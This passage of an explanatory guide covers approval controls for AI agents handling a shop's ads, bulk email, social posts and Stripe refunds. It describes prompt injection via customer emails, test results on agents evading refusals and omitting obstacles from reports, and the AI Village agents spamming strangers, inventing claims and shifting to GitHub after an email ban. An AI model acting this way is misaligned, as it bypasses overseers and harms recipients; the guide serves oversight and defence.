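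Meta's *Get started* lists separate permissions for reading ads and for managing them, but none for budgets or activation alone. To let the agent edit ad text but not change the budget, the owner would need a rule in addition to the permission.

Meta also warns that an agent may follow malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, which is known as prompt injection, and advises against giving management permissions to agents that process untrusted content. The shoe shop's agent reads customers' emails and has access to the ad account, so a stranger could write a complaint with a hidden instruction to raise the ad budget. Using separate agents for complaints and ads would remove this route, but the ads agent would no longer learn directly what customers complain about.

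Agencies used to set rules one account at a time. Developers can now set them for many accounts at once and apply them when a new client joins. An agency with 40 clients could block budget changes in every account on the same afternoon. It could also loosen the rules for all 40 by mistake, so changing the rules arguably needs more care than changing any one budget.

### A budget is a limit

Most spending decisions come after the owner's approval, even if nobody changes the budget. When someone opens a page or an app with space for an ad, the platform usually runs an automatic auction among advertisers. The platform decides whether the shoe shop takes part, how much to bid and which ad to show. No person could approve each of these decisions before the page loads.

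Suppose a click costs the shop 50 cents on average, and one in every hundred showings leads to a click. The $50 daily budget then buys 100 clicks, which takes 10,000 showings. Over thirty days, the platform buys 300,000 showings for the shop based on one approval.

A daily ad budget works like the spending limit on a company card. A manager who gives an employee a card doesn't approve each taxi ride. She sets the limit, explains what the card is for and reads the statement afterwards. With an ad budget, the platform's bidding software spends the money, and the goal, bid and audience that the agent filled in serve as its instructions. If the goal is wrong, the platform can stay within its limit every day and still waste the whole amount.

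The limit is also looser than it looks. Google treats a daily budget as an average, because demand varies from day to day. Under its long-standing rule for most campaigns, Google Ads can spend up to twice the average daily budget in one day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month. (The odd figure is the average number of days in a month.) For the shoe shop, the two ceilings are:

- 2 × $50 = $100 in a day
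- 30.4 × $50 = $1,520 in a month

Google can change these multiples, and some campaign types have their own, so the owner should confirm them for her campaign. If they apply, she can be charged at most $1,520 for a full month, only $20 more than thirty days at $50. A short campaign can exceed her expectations by much more. If she runs the ad from Friday to Sunday, she probably expects to spend $150, but the daily ceiling would allow $300, and the monthly ceiling is too high to prevent that.

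The same thing can happen if she stops a longer campaign early. After fifteen days she would expect a bill of $750, but in the extreme case Google has spent $100 every day and the bill is $1,500. Had she let the campaign run, Google would have had to spend almost nothing for the rest of the month to stay under the ceiling. This extreme is unlikely, though a busy sale could push spending some way towards it.

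The daily ceiling also limits how much a typing error can cost. If the agent enters $500 instead of $50 and the owner doesn't look until the next morning, the campaign could have spent $1,000. An approval request that reads "$50 a day" is accurate, but the owner can see what she is agreeing to more clearly if it reads "up to $100 on any day and $1,520 in a month."

### Starting, raising, moving and pausing

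The owner might be tempted to give the agent one general permission to manage the budget. That would cover actions with quite different consequences.

Starting a new campaign is the easiest step to control, because the platform can hold the finished campaign while the owner reviews it. She can also pause it once it is live, but that doesn't recover the money spent on ads people have already seen or withdraw an offer they have read. If the ad promised half price by mistake, some customers will still expect it.

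Raising a live campaign's budget can cost more than starting a new campaign, even though it looks like a smaller step. A new $50 campaign adds $50 a day, while raising an existing one from $50 to $200 adds $150. Once the owner knows about the increase, she can set the budget back to $50 in seconds, but she will still have paid for whatever ran in between. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* describes a tool that shows the changes in an account's activity log, so an agent could send her a list every morning. Checking the log itself is safer, since the agent's list may leave out its own mistake.

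Moving money between campaigns can lose a shop customers even when total spending stays the same. Say the shop spends $50 a day on ads for walking shoes and $50 on ads for sandals, and the agent shifts $20 from sandals to walking shoes. A limit on total spending wouldn't stop the change, because the total is still $100. But if the sandal ads were bringing in customers who would have come back for years, the shop loses such customers without seeing any extra cost. Restoring the old budgets doesn't recover the missed sales.

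A transfer of this kind usually takes two separate edits, so there is also a risk that only the first succeeds. If that happens, the shop spends $120 a day if the agent raised the walking shoe budget first, and $80 if it cut the sandal budget first. An agent that moves money should make the cut first and check that it worked before raising the other budget.

Agents can also suggest such transfers faster than an owner can think about them. Levitan and Patel quote Cedric Yarish of AdManage, an ad software company, who tested Meta's server on an account with 270 ads and got five specific recommendations in under five seconds. The owner still needs to know why the sandals did badly, because a week of rain would be a poor reason to cut their budget for the rest of the summer.

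Pausing is the safest of these actions for the shop's bank balance, because it stops new spending. An owner who wants to let the agent act without asking could reasonably start here, for example by letting it pause any ad that links to a sold-out shoe. Pausing can also lose sales, though. If the agent misreads a delay in the sales data and pauses the shop's best campaign on the first morning of the sale, the owner can restart it that afternoon, but the morning's customers may have bought elsewhere.

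With X's tools, an owner can let an agent stop an ad at night but require her approval before the ad runs again. The agent pauses a line item with `update_line_item` but needs `activate_line_item` to restart it, so her software can ask her only about the activation tools. She should still restrict `update_line_item`, because the agent can also use it to change the budget of a line item that is already running.

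Pausing an ad is better than deleting it. Pausing stops the spending just as well and keeps the audience, text and settings in case the owner wants them back. Levitan and Patel list deletion among the things Meta's server can do, and an agent told to "get rid of" a weak campaign might choose it.

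## Social media posts and bulk email

The shoe shop's owner can pause a faulty ad campaign, but she can't recall the discount email, so she has to find any mistake before it goes out. Many possible mistakes aren't in the wording.

### From segment to release

Suppose the shop wants to offer subscribers 20% off sandals until Sunday night. The agent begins with the segment, the group of people who will get the email. If the owner asks for "subscribers who haven't bought anything since May", the agent turns this into a rule the email service can apply to its customer records.

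The result depends on how the agent interprets the shop's data. *Can AI agents actually run marketing campaigns?*, an article by Janelle P for the marketing software company Customer.io, gives the example of a field called `cname` with no description. It could hold a company's name or a customer's, and the agent will sometimes guess wrong. In the shoe shop, a field called `last_order` might or might not count returned orders, and the finished email would look the same either way.

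Next, the agent writes the subject line and text and adds the links. The owner then gets a test send, a copy of the email in her inbox. She can spot a missing picture or a broken layout in it, but not a wrong segment, because she is the only recipient. If the agent changes the email afterwards, she needs another test.

The agent then stages the final version, with the segment attached, and the owner decides whether to release it. She could first send it to 500 of the 20,000 subscribers, chosen at random, and wait an hour. If the discount code doesn't work, a few of them will probably complain before the other 19,500 get the email. But if the discount is too generous, she won't find that out in an hour.

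### What to check besides the wording

The quickest way to check the recipient list is to look at its size. If the owner expects 20,000 people and the email service shows 31,000, the agent may have included people who gave their address only for delivery updates. A list of the right size can still include the wrong people, so she should also open a few customer records, especially those near the rule's cutoff, such as someone who bought on the last day of May. Some subscribers fit the rule but shouldn't get the sandal offer, such as a customer who is still waiting for an answer to her complaint that the shop's shoes injured her.

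Consent needs a separate check, because having someone's address doesn't mean they agreed to get advertising. US federal law generally lets a business email people until they opt out, while EU rules usually require consent first, with an exception for existing customers. The shop's records should show where each person signed up, what for, and whether they have since unsubscribed. Email services normally skip people who unsubscribed through them, but they can't skip someone who opted out in a reply to a support worker unless the worker recorded it. An agent that imports an old spreadsheet to enlarge the audience could add back hundreds of people who had asked to leave the list.

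The offer's terms must match both what the owner intends and how the shop's checkout applies the discount. "20% off sandals until Sunday" leaves unclear whether the discount applies to sandals already on sale. If the discount code expires at midnight on Saturday, the email is wrong even if it follows her brief exactly.

The owner can best check the links by clicking through from the test email, putting a pair of sandals in the basket and entering the code. She should try the unsubscribe link too. Customer.io's agent can't do this for her because, according to the company's guide, *Ask the agent*, it can search the web but can't open a link and read the page.

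When to send the email depends on things outside it, such as whether the sandals are in stock and whether anyone is there to answer questions. If the email goes out at five on a Friday and the shop reopens on Monday, customers whose code doesn't work won't get help until after the offer has ended.

### Customer.io's default settings

By default, Customer.io's agent can create drafts and edit items that aren't in use, but it can't change live automations, segments in use or one-time sends. An automation is a series of messages that starts when a customer does something, such as signing up. The default settings also prevent the agent from triggering a send or deleting people from the database, according to *AI settings*. The agent can therefore draft the whole discount email, which is a one-time send, but the owner has to send it herself.

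The protection for segments is useful for a less obvious reason. Suppose a live automation sends a welcome email to everyone in the segment "new customers". An agent asked to tidy up the segments might redefine this one as anyone who bought this year. People who have been customers for months could then get the welcome email, even though nobody changed the email itself.

An account administrator can turn on a setting called "Edit live data". The agent can then change whatever the user's own permissions allow, but in the default "Ask" mode it stops for approval before each change to live data. (Users can switch to an automatic mode, in which a second AI model approves the changes.)

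An owner who approves changes separately can miss their combined effect. On Monday the owner might agree to widen a live automation's segment from 2,000 people to 6,000, and on Tuesday to raise its discount from 10% to 20%. Each change may look reasonable, but together they offer twice the discount to three times as many people.

The setting also covers only the agent in Customer.io's own interface. Other ways of connecting an agent have different rules.

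| Where the agent works | Live changes by default | How this can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer.io's interface | Not allowed | An administrator allows them, and the agent asks before each one unless the user chooses automatic mode |
| Slack | Not allowed | An administrator turns on two settings, and a person approves each change |
| Outside AI software, through MCP | Not allowed | An administrator turns on a separate MCP setting |
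| Customer.io's command-line tool | Whatever its access token allows | The shop uses a token with narrower rights |

As the last row shows, a coding agent that uses the command-line tool with a powerful token can change live campaigns even when "Edit live data" is off. This could surprise an owner who assumes that leaving the setting off keeps every agent out of her live campaigns.

In Slack, the agent posts a card that explains the proposed change and lists the permissions and workspace it needs. Approval lasts about five minutes and covers only that change. *Use the Customer.io agent in Slack* notes that anyone in the channel with a linked account and access to the workspace can approve, not just the person who asked. A colleague who has never opened the email could therefore approve a change to it.

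Customer.io also offers routines, which are tasks that its agent repeats on a schedule. They can read and analyse data and email a summary to the user, but they can't change campaigns or segments. For example, the shoe shop could get a weekly report on spam complaints. According to *Routines*, a routine pauses after three failures in a row by default and shows an error on its settings page. An owner who relies on the weekly email might think a missing report means there are no problems.

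### Drafts and scheduled posts

When the owner is away, a scheduled post still goes out unless someone stops it, while a draft waits until someone sends or publishes it. The difference hardly matters while she is at her desk.

Suppose the agent prepares a post announcing the sandal sale for nine o'clock on Friday, and the owner falls ill on Thursday. If the post stays a draft, the sale opens without an announcement and the shop loses some customers. If the agent scheduled it, the post appears on time, even if the supplier cancelled the sandals on Thursday afternoon.

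Buffer, which makes software for scheduling social media posts, tells users that an agent's posts arrive in their queue "as drafts or scheduled posts" and that nothing publishes without their seeing it first. That is a fair description of drafts, but whether a user sees a scheduled post first depends on whether she checks it. In one of Buffer's sample requests, the user asks the assistant to schedule a post for nine the next morning. She can review it before then, but Buffer describes no step that makes her do so. She may have already read the text in the chat, but if she asked for a week of posts in one sentence, she may not have read any of them.

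An agent can also change a post after the owner has checked it. In Buffer's *How to Post on Social Media from Claude* (2026), employee Tamilore Oladipo describes asking Claude to rewrite a line in a post already in the queue. This is handy, but a post the owner approved on Monday could have a different opening by Thursday. The safest rule is to return any edited post to draft until someone has read the new version.

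Buffer's own list of what an agent can do includes creating and scheduling posts, but not publishing them immediately. However, Glama's *buffer mcp*, a listing for a third-party connector, includes "publish now" among the options for a new post. Even without that option, an agent that chooses the posting time could presumably schedule a post for two minutes later, leaving the owner little chance to stop it.

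Scheduling is a sensible default for a post about holiday opening hours, because customers need the information on time and the shop can delete the post if it's wrong. The discount email should stay a draft until the owner has checked it. She can then schedule it herself.

Customer.io's *Schedule an automation* (2026) describes setting both a start and a stop time, for instance for a limited offer. A shop can then stop sending a discount when it ends on Sunday night, even if the owner is away.

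### Text written separately for each recipient

The owner can read the email when everyone gets nearly the same one. But a Customer.io campaign can also have an AI language model write part of each person's message from their data when they reach a certain step, and the text doesn't exist until then. Reading 20,000 such emails at ten seconds each would take almost 56 hours.

*LLM actions in action (and prompts you can steal)* names Pitch, a presentation software company, as one of the first companies to run a live campaign with fully AI-generated email content. Customer.io's guide to the feature, *LLM actions* (2026), warns that such emails contain text the sender's team hasn't reviewed, and advises against using them for sensitive matters. It suggests having Customer.io's agent write a template instead, which a person can read before it goes out.

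If the shoe shop still wants individual text for each customer, the owner can approve a template with a gap in it, the data the model may use to fill the gap, and limits on what it may write. The subject line, discount, end date and links belong in the fixed part. For example, the model might be allowed to write only one sentence about sandals, using the customer's first name and last purchase but not her complaints or returns.

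Limiting the data the model receives is more reliable than giving it instructions, because it can't mention a complaint that it never receives, but it may not follow an instruction such as "don't promise a discount". A software check could replace any sentence that contains a percent sign or a price, though it would miss "half off".

The owner also has to approve the fallback, the text that appears when the model's text is missing. If a customer record lacks a field that the instructions need, and the owner hasn't planned for this, the model step fails and the customer moves on to the next step, which could be the email. Customer.io charges for the model in credits and, according to *AI credits*, uses fallback values once they run out. If the shop's credits ran out halfway through the list, 10,000 people could get fallback text that the owner may have written in a hurry because she expected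 few people to see it.

She can test the instructions on sample customers before launch, but a small sample misses rare mistakes. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 1% of the emails, or 200 of the 20,000. If she reads 50 random examples, she has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no mistakes. She would have to read about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. She would do better to add customers whose records are most likely to cause mistakes, such as those with no recorded name or no past orders.

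Some mistakes don't show in the text. An email that asks whether a customer's father likes his new shoes may look charming in a sample, and the owner won't know that the father has died unless she opens the record. The model also writes new emails when the campaign runs, and their wording may differ from the samples.

Customer.io appears to offer a way around that last problem. The model's text normally expires when a customer leaves the campaign, but the shop can store it on the customer's profile instead. The shop could then generate all the sentences, check a sample, and send the same sentences in a later email.

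The owner could also write, say, five sentences herself, for hikers, parents, commuters and so on, and have the model choose which one suits each customer. The model will sometimes send the hiking sentence to a commuter, but it can't send anything she hasn't read.

Personalised text can annoy people even when it's accurate. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) complains about a sharp increase in promotional emails that an AI has apparently customised for hundreds of strangers. He finds them worse than ordinary mass mail because they are "fundamentally dishonest". The shoe shop has a better excuse, since its subscribers know the shop and did buy the shoes it mentions. But a sentence implying that the owner had been thinking about a particular customer would still be untrue.

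### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a nonprofit project that gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and broad goals, and publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, its organisers asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mostly to software developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page about that week. Some agents checked that each email had gone out by looking for Gmail's confirmation and then for the message in the Sent folder, but they had far less evidence that anyone wanted the emails. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found developers' email addresses in the records of their code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share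 code, even when the developers' profiles hid those addresses.

Dan Abramov, a developer, replied that spamming people isn't a kindness and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the subject. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, wrote back "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the language Go, was furious and said so publicly.

The exact order of events is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the organisers' narrative, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. The narrative seems to place van Rossum's complaint roughly twenty minutes before the email that prompted it, judging by the agents' logs in Willison (2025), *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

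The organisers had already seen problems with outreach. Tekofsky reports in the project's own review, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, that Claude agents had earlier tried to send about 300 emails while working on poverty and on a game. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had sent the rest to addresses that didn't exist.

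Willison argued that the real fault was letting agents email strangers without human review, since everyone knows that agents make mistakes. That seems right, but a reviewer would have had to consider more than the text. The email to Pike described his work in warm, detailed terms, and someone checking only the wording could easily have approved it. The problem was that Pike hadn't asked to hear from an AI. A reviewer who saw one email at a time could also have missed that the agents were sending hundreds.

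On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The organisers also added this to the agents' standing instructions. The agents stopped the emails but began preparing contributions to other people's code on GitHub, another way to bother the same people that the email rule didn't cover. About half an hour later, Binksmith ruled out unsolicited contributions and comments there as well.

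Binksmith admitted in his reply to Willison that the organisers should probably have changed the instructions sooner. They later added an approval step. Binksmith explained in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) that an agent must now submit the recipient and the content before it contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people. The organisers approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. They chose this test because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

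Agents can still reply without approval to people who wrote to them first. The approval step also relies on the agents' cooperation. When the organisers deny a request, they tell the agent not to send the message, but it still has a computer and an email account. Willison first thought that cutting off the agents' accounts would work better than instructions, but then realised that an agent with an open web browser could sign up for a new email address.

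## How an approval step is built and enforced

When the AI Village's organisers deny an agent's request to send an email, they rely on the agent to obey. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds can also enforce approval more firmly, either in the software that runs the agent or in the payment service.

| Where the shop enforces approval | What happens to the $120 refund | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
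| An instruction to the model | The model asks the owner and waits for her answer | The model recognises that it should ask, and does |
| The software that runs the agent | The software stops the refund call and shows it to the owner | The developer has marked the right tools, and the agent can't reach the money another way |
| The service that executes the action | The payment company holds the refund until the owner approves | The service can tell the agent from the owner, and a rule covers the action |

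### Telling the model to ask

The shoe shop's owner can write "Ask me before you refund money or email a customer" in the agent's standing instructions. This takes a minute and requires no programming. An instruction can also cover cases that ordinary software can't pick out, such as replies that promise a customer something new.

The weakness of instructing a model to ask for approval is that the model determines each time whether the instruction applies. If it wrongly classifies a refund as not needing approval, it issues the refund without asking anyone.

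OpenAI measures how often its models ask for confirmation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a report on safety tests, covers the model's operation of a computer for a user. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out the actions that need the user's agreement, and includes the policy in the model's instructions. Developers can supply their own policy.

The flagship model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, came within 0.02 of those scores. The scores are presumably the share of test cases in which the model asked for confirmation when it should have. At Sol's rate for financial transactions, an agent would make six of every 300 refunds without asking, though a shop's refunds may be easier or harder than OpenAI's test cases.

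The general confirmation rate has hardly changed since early 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent with confirmation prompts before critical actions. Operator's first model showed these prompts in 92% of test cases. Its successor in May 2025 showed them in 94%, and OpenAI reported that it did so before every financial transaction in the test set. The comparison is rough because the tests may have changed since then.

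These rates don't measure how much harm the questions prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) comes closer. OpenAI gave its models tasks in workplace software such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records to make mistakes likely. It then compared how often things went wrong with and without the confirmation policy.

| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
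|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy is well worth having because it cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, though it had much less effect on messages. Astra made slightly fewer unauthorised transactions without the policy than Sol did with it, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the instruction. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in roughly one test in 23. The tests were deliberately hard, so a shop shouldn't expect that rate in daily use, but it shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to prevent unauthorised transactions.

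A newer model isn't always better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it failed to do so reliably in internal tests, Reuters reported. Customer messages can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, which is a reason to enforce approval outside the model. In OpenAI's tests, attacks using such hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

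### Pausing the agent

A language model can't move money by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 1047, $120", and the software that runs the agent carries it out. That software can hold the call until a person approves it, whether or not the model requests approval.

Developers rarely have to build an approval step from scratch. Agent frameworks, which are ready-made kits of code, all now include one, according to Holloran (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*. Laravel, a web application framework, added one to its AI kit this year, and Van Johnson (2026) explains it using the example of a refund tool in *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API for Approving Agent Tool Calls*.

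The developer adds one line to the refund tool to mark it as requiring approval. When the model calls the tool, Laravel passes the pending call to the shop's own application instead of running it. The application shows the owner the tool's name and its arguments, in this case the order number and the amount.

The owner may not look at the request for hours, so the system has to save the conversation and the pending call, usually in a database. Otherwise, a server restart could wipe out the request, and neither the owner nor the customer would hear of it again.

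The owner can approve the call, deny it with a reason that the agent sees, or change the arguments and approve the new version. If she notices scuffed soles in the customer's photo, she can lower the refund from $120 to $90, which a support worker using Zendesk's auto assist can't do. The agent then continues from where it stopped, takes her decision into account, and should write a reply that mentions $90. Approving the refund doesn't approve the reply, so if she wants to check that too, the developer has to mark the tool that sends it.

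The software also has to match each decision to the right request. Suppose a $120 refund and a $60 refund are both waiting, and the owner approves only the $60 one. If the software records just "approved", it could release the wrong refund.

Intercom prevents this kind of mix-up when another system answers for Fin's reviewer. According to Intercom's *Submit human input to a Fin Procedure HITL step*, the answer must include the identifier of the step at which Fin paused and a value for every field the reviewer was supposed to fill in. The system must also use the credentials of an administrator with access to the conversation. Stackbone, a small developer project, has its approval system sign each decision with a secret key, so the software can check where an approval came from before it continues.

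The software also has to enforce denials, because an agent may try to get past one. In one of its Astra tests, OpenAI examined what models do after an automatic reviewer refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The software should therefore keep a refused refund closed until a person reopens it, instead of just telling the agent "no".

### Separate credentials

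A pause in the software protects only the tools the developer has marked. If a developer later adds a tool for store credit and forgets to mark it, the agent can issue credit without asking anyone. The pause also does little if the agent has a password or access key that lets it make refunds directly.

PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a software vendor's guide, recommends a stricter design. The agent has a tool that writes proposals to a queue but no tool that executes anything. Each proposal stays pending until a person approves or denies it, and a separate program carries out the approved ones.

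For the shoe shop, this means two sets of credentials. Suppose the shop takes card payments through Stripe, a payment company. A program identifies itself to Stripe with an API key, a long code sent with each request. Stripe offers restricted keys, which work only for the requests their permissions allow, as Stripe's *API permissions reference* explains. The shop could give the agent a key that lets it look up payments, and give only the separate program a key that can refund them.

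This restores the separation of duties between clerk and manager. The agent can still propose a wrong refund, but it can't pay one.

This kind of permission covers a type of request, so it doesn't distinguish a $12 refund from a $1,200 one. Limiting the amount requires another check. TapPass, a small vendor whose software passes agents' requests to services such as Stripe, gives a sample rule that allows refunds of up to €50 and only from agents with a certain role. The separate program could apply a similar limit to every proposal in the queue, even those the owner has approved, in case she misread a figure.

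### The $120 refund in Stripe

Stripe can also hold the refund until someone approves it. Businesses can require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how this works for agents. Every refund the agent makes has to go through Stripe, so this control doesn't depend on how well the shop's developer built the agent.

The owner first gives the agent an API key with an agent tag. Stripe then treats the agent as separate from her, even though both work in the same account. Nobody can approve their own request, so this separation lets a shop with a single user require the owner's approval for the agent's refunds, though it has no second person to approve the owner's own.

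Stripe maintains default rules for agent-tagged keys, so she doesn't have to write one for refunds. The defaults also cover subscription cancellations, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, and currency conversions. She can change or delete them. They don't apply to ordinary keys, so the shop has to make sure the agent uses a tagged key.

When the agent requests the $120 refund, the default rule interrupts the request before any money moves. Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and automatically creates an approval request.

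The agent's software can now attach a justification, such as "Unworn pair returned on day 12, within the 30-day policy". The owner can edit the rule to add instructions on what a justification should contain. Stripe has the payment but not the photos of the shoes, so she still has to check the shop's order record.

The owner reviews the request on Stripe's website or in its phone app. She should name herself individually as a reviewer, because Stripe doesn't email people who are reviewers only through a role such as administrator. If she approves, Stripe completes the refund without further action by the agent. If she denies it, nothing changes. If she does neither, the request expires after 14 days.

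The agent's software should treat the `approval_required` error as "waiting", because the error can look to a program like any other failure. An agent that misread it might tell the customer that the shop can't refund her, or it might try again and presumably create a second request for the same refund.

The shop should also wait for Stripe's success event before it tells the customer that the money is on its way. Stripe reports approval and success as separate events, because a refund that the owner has approved can still fail.

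### Stripe's conditions

An administrator can narrow a rule with three kinds of conditions.

| Condition | Example for the shoe shop |
|---|---|
| Amount | Hold refunds above $100 |
| Actor | Hold refunds requested with an agent-tagged key |
| Rate | Hold refunds once there have been more than ten in an hour |

The rate condition catches mistakes that an amount condition misses. Suppose the agent misreads a courier's delay as forty lost parcels and starts refunding $60 for each. No refund is above $100, so with only an amount condition, the shop would pay out all $2,400. With a limit of ten refunds an hour, it would pay $600 before Stripe held the next one.

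Only one active rule can apply to an action, but an administrator can join several conditions within it using "and" or "or". A rule that holds refunds above $100 *or* after the tenth in an hour would catch the courier mistake, but the same rule with "and" would hold none of the $60 refunds because they are all below $100.

A rule can also block an action instead of holding it for approval. The shoe shop sells only in dollars, so its agent has no reason to convert currencies, and the owner may prefer not to get requests to approve conversions. Stripe can also require approval for changes to the approval rules, so that one administrator in a larger team can't quietly loosen them.

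Stripe can hold the $120, but not the reply to the customer or the discount email, because those are sent outside Stripe. Each of the shop's other services needs its own control, such as the account rules that Meta offers for ads.

Other payment services have made different choices. Sequence, which automates money transfers, turns approval on by default for each new API key and automatically denies a request if nobody answers within 24 hours. It sends the owner a link by text message and email, and the agent can show her the same link in their chat. She approves or denies the request on the linked page, which shows exactly what the agent wants to do and the reason it gave.

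### What the approval has to cover

An approval step that cannot be skipped can still let a wrong action through. Holloran argues that pausing the agent is the easy part, and that protection depends on the approval screen, the policy behind it and what happens when the agent resumes.

The approval should cover exactly the text, recipients and amount that the reviewer saw. In a sample request from Stackbone, the title, "Refund $49.00 to Jane Doe?", and the amount, 4,900 cents, are separate fields. If a faulty program put different amounts in them, the owner could approve a title showing $49 while the shop refunded $490. To prevent this, the screen should take its figures from the same fields that the refund will use.

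Holloran's advice is to "show the arguments, not the model's story". OpenAI's system card gives some support for this. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might write "refund ready" without mentioning that it never found the return in the warehouse records. PromptQL suggests showing the reviewer which record the action touches, what is there now, what will change and why, with a link to the original conversation. For the refund, the current record could show that the shop has already paid this customer $40 back.

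For the discount email, the screen needs to show the final text and the actual recipients. If the email service reapplies the segment's rule when it sends, the list may have grown. The owner might approve an email to 20,000 people on Monday and send it to 26,000 on Thursday, after an import of old customers. The shop can prevent this by saving the approved list, or by asking her again if anyone has been added.

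Any change to an item after approval should cancel the approval. Otherwise, the agent could shorten an approved email and drop the words "excludes sale items", and the shop would owe 20,000 people a discount it never meant to give. A common way to detect changes is to calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every character of the text, the recipients and the amount. The software stores the hash with the approval and calculates it again just before carrying out the action. If the two hashes differ, the item goes back to the reviewer.

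A digital signature can protect a request in a similar way. In an example from Sill, another small project, a signed refund request contains the action, the reason, the maximum amount, the currency and the merchant. Changing any of these would invalidate the signature. But the signature appears to come from the agent's key, so it would show that the request is unaltered but not that a person approved it.

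Even an unchanged request can become wrong, so the software should check the facts again at execution. Suppose the customer asks for her $120 back on Monday, but a support worker sends her a new pair of shoes on Wednesday instead. If the owner then approves the refund on Friday, the customer gets both the shoes and the money. Stripe has no record of the exchange, which is only in the shop's order system. Stripe also completes the refund as soon as the owner approves it, so the shop can't check in between. The shop's software should instead update the owner's information before she decides, or withdraw the request when the new pair ships. An approved email also needs a last check, because people may have unsubscribed since the owner saw the list.

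Each approval should be carried out only once. Say the order came to $260 and the $120 refund is for one of two pairs. The shop's program sends the refund to Stripe, but the connection drops before a response arrives. Without confirmation that the refund went through, the program tries again, and the customer could receive $240. To prevent this, the program can attach an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt. When Stripe receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first attempt instead of paying again. TapPass adds such a key automatically, based on the request's log entry. The key doesn't help if the agent makes a new request with a different key, so the shop should also check for another open refund on the same order.

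Approvals and requests should both expire. If the owner is clearing old requests on Monday morning and approves last week's email without checking the date, 20,000 people get a discount code that stopped working on Sunday. The right time limit depends on the action. Stripe's 14 days may suit a refund, but the request for the sandal email should expire when the sale ends. The shop sets Fin's time limits, which cover only the wait for an answer. If the owner approves the email on Saturday but the email service is down until Monday, her approval should also expire, and the software should ask her again instead of sending the email late.

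Finally, the shop needs a log that the agent can't edit. Stripe records when someone creates, approves or denies a request, and when someone changes a rule. The shop's own log should also keep the exact text, recipients and amount that were approved, because the time of an approval won't help much when a customer says she was promised $120 and received $90. If the log contains only the agent's latest draft, the owner can't tell whether she approved the wrong amount or the software changed it afterwards. Each approver also needs their own login, because if the owner and her bookkeeper share one, the log can't show which of them approved the refund.

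## Choosing which actions to hold for approval

The shoe shop can make its agent wait for approval before any action, but the owner has limited time for approvals. Regulators and AI companies have published fairly similar criteria for choosing which actions a person should review. These criteria often conflict, and comparing the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review can settle some of the conflicts.

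### The criteria in use

Most lists of criteria for requiring approval include whether the company can undo the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. IMDA also notes that a change can be hard to reverse because of its consequences, such as a sale. A shop can delete an order confirmation with the wrong price from its records, but the customer still has her copy and may insist on that price.

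OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* suggests rating each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A rating for each tool is easy to enforce, but one tool can take actions with very different risks. For example, the shop's agent uses the same tool to tell a customer where her parcel is and to promise her a refund.

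A limit on the amount, such as the $100 in one of Intercom's refund examples for Fin, can separate small refunds from large ones, but it applies only when the shop pays out money. If the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, no money moves, so the limit doesn't apply, even if the customer had a legal right to the refund.

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to make sure that their agents respect customers' rights over faulty goods and cancelled orders, and that any price reduction is genuine. It also says that fixing a faulty agent quickly is especially important if the agent reaches many people or deals with vulnerable customers. A bulk email reaches its recipients before anyone can fix the agent, so wide reach is also a reason to hold an email for approval.

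The criteria conflict most clearly when a reply makes a promise. A customer asks whether she can return her sandals after a six-week holiday, and the agent drafts, "Of course, take all the time you need." The reply reaches one person and moves no money, so a rule based on amount or reach wouldn't hold it for approval. But it waives the shop's 30-day return limit, and the shop may have to honor the promise.

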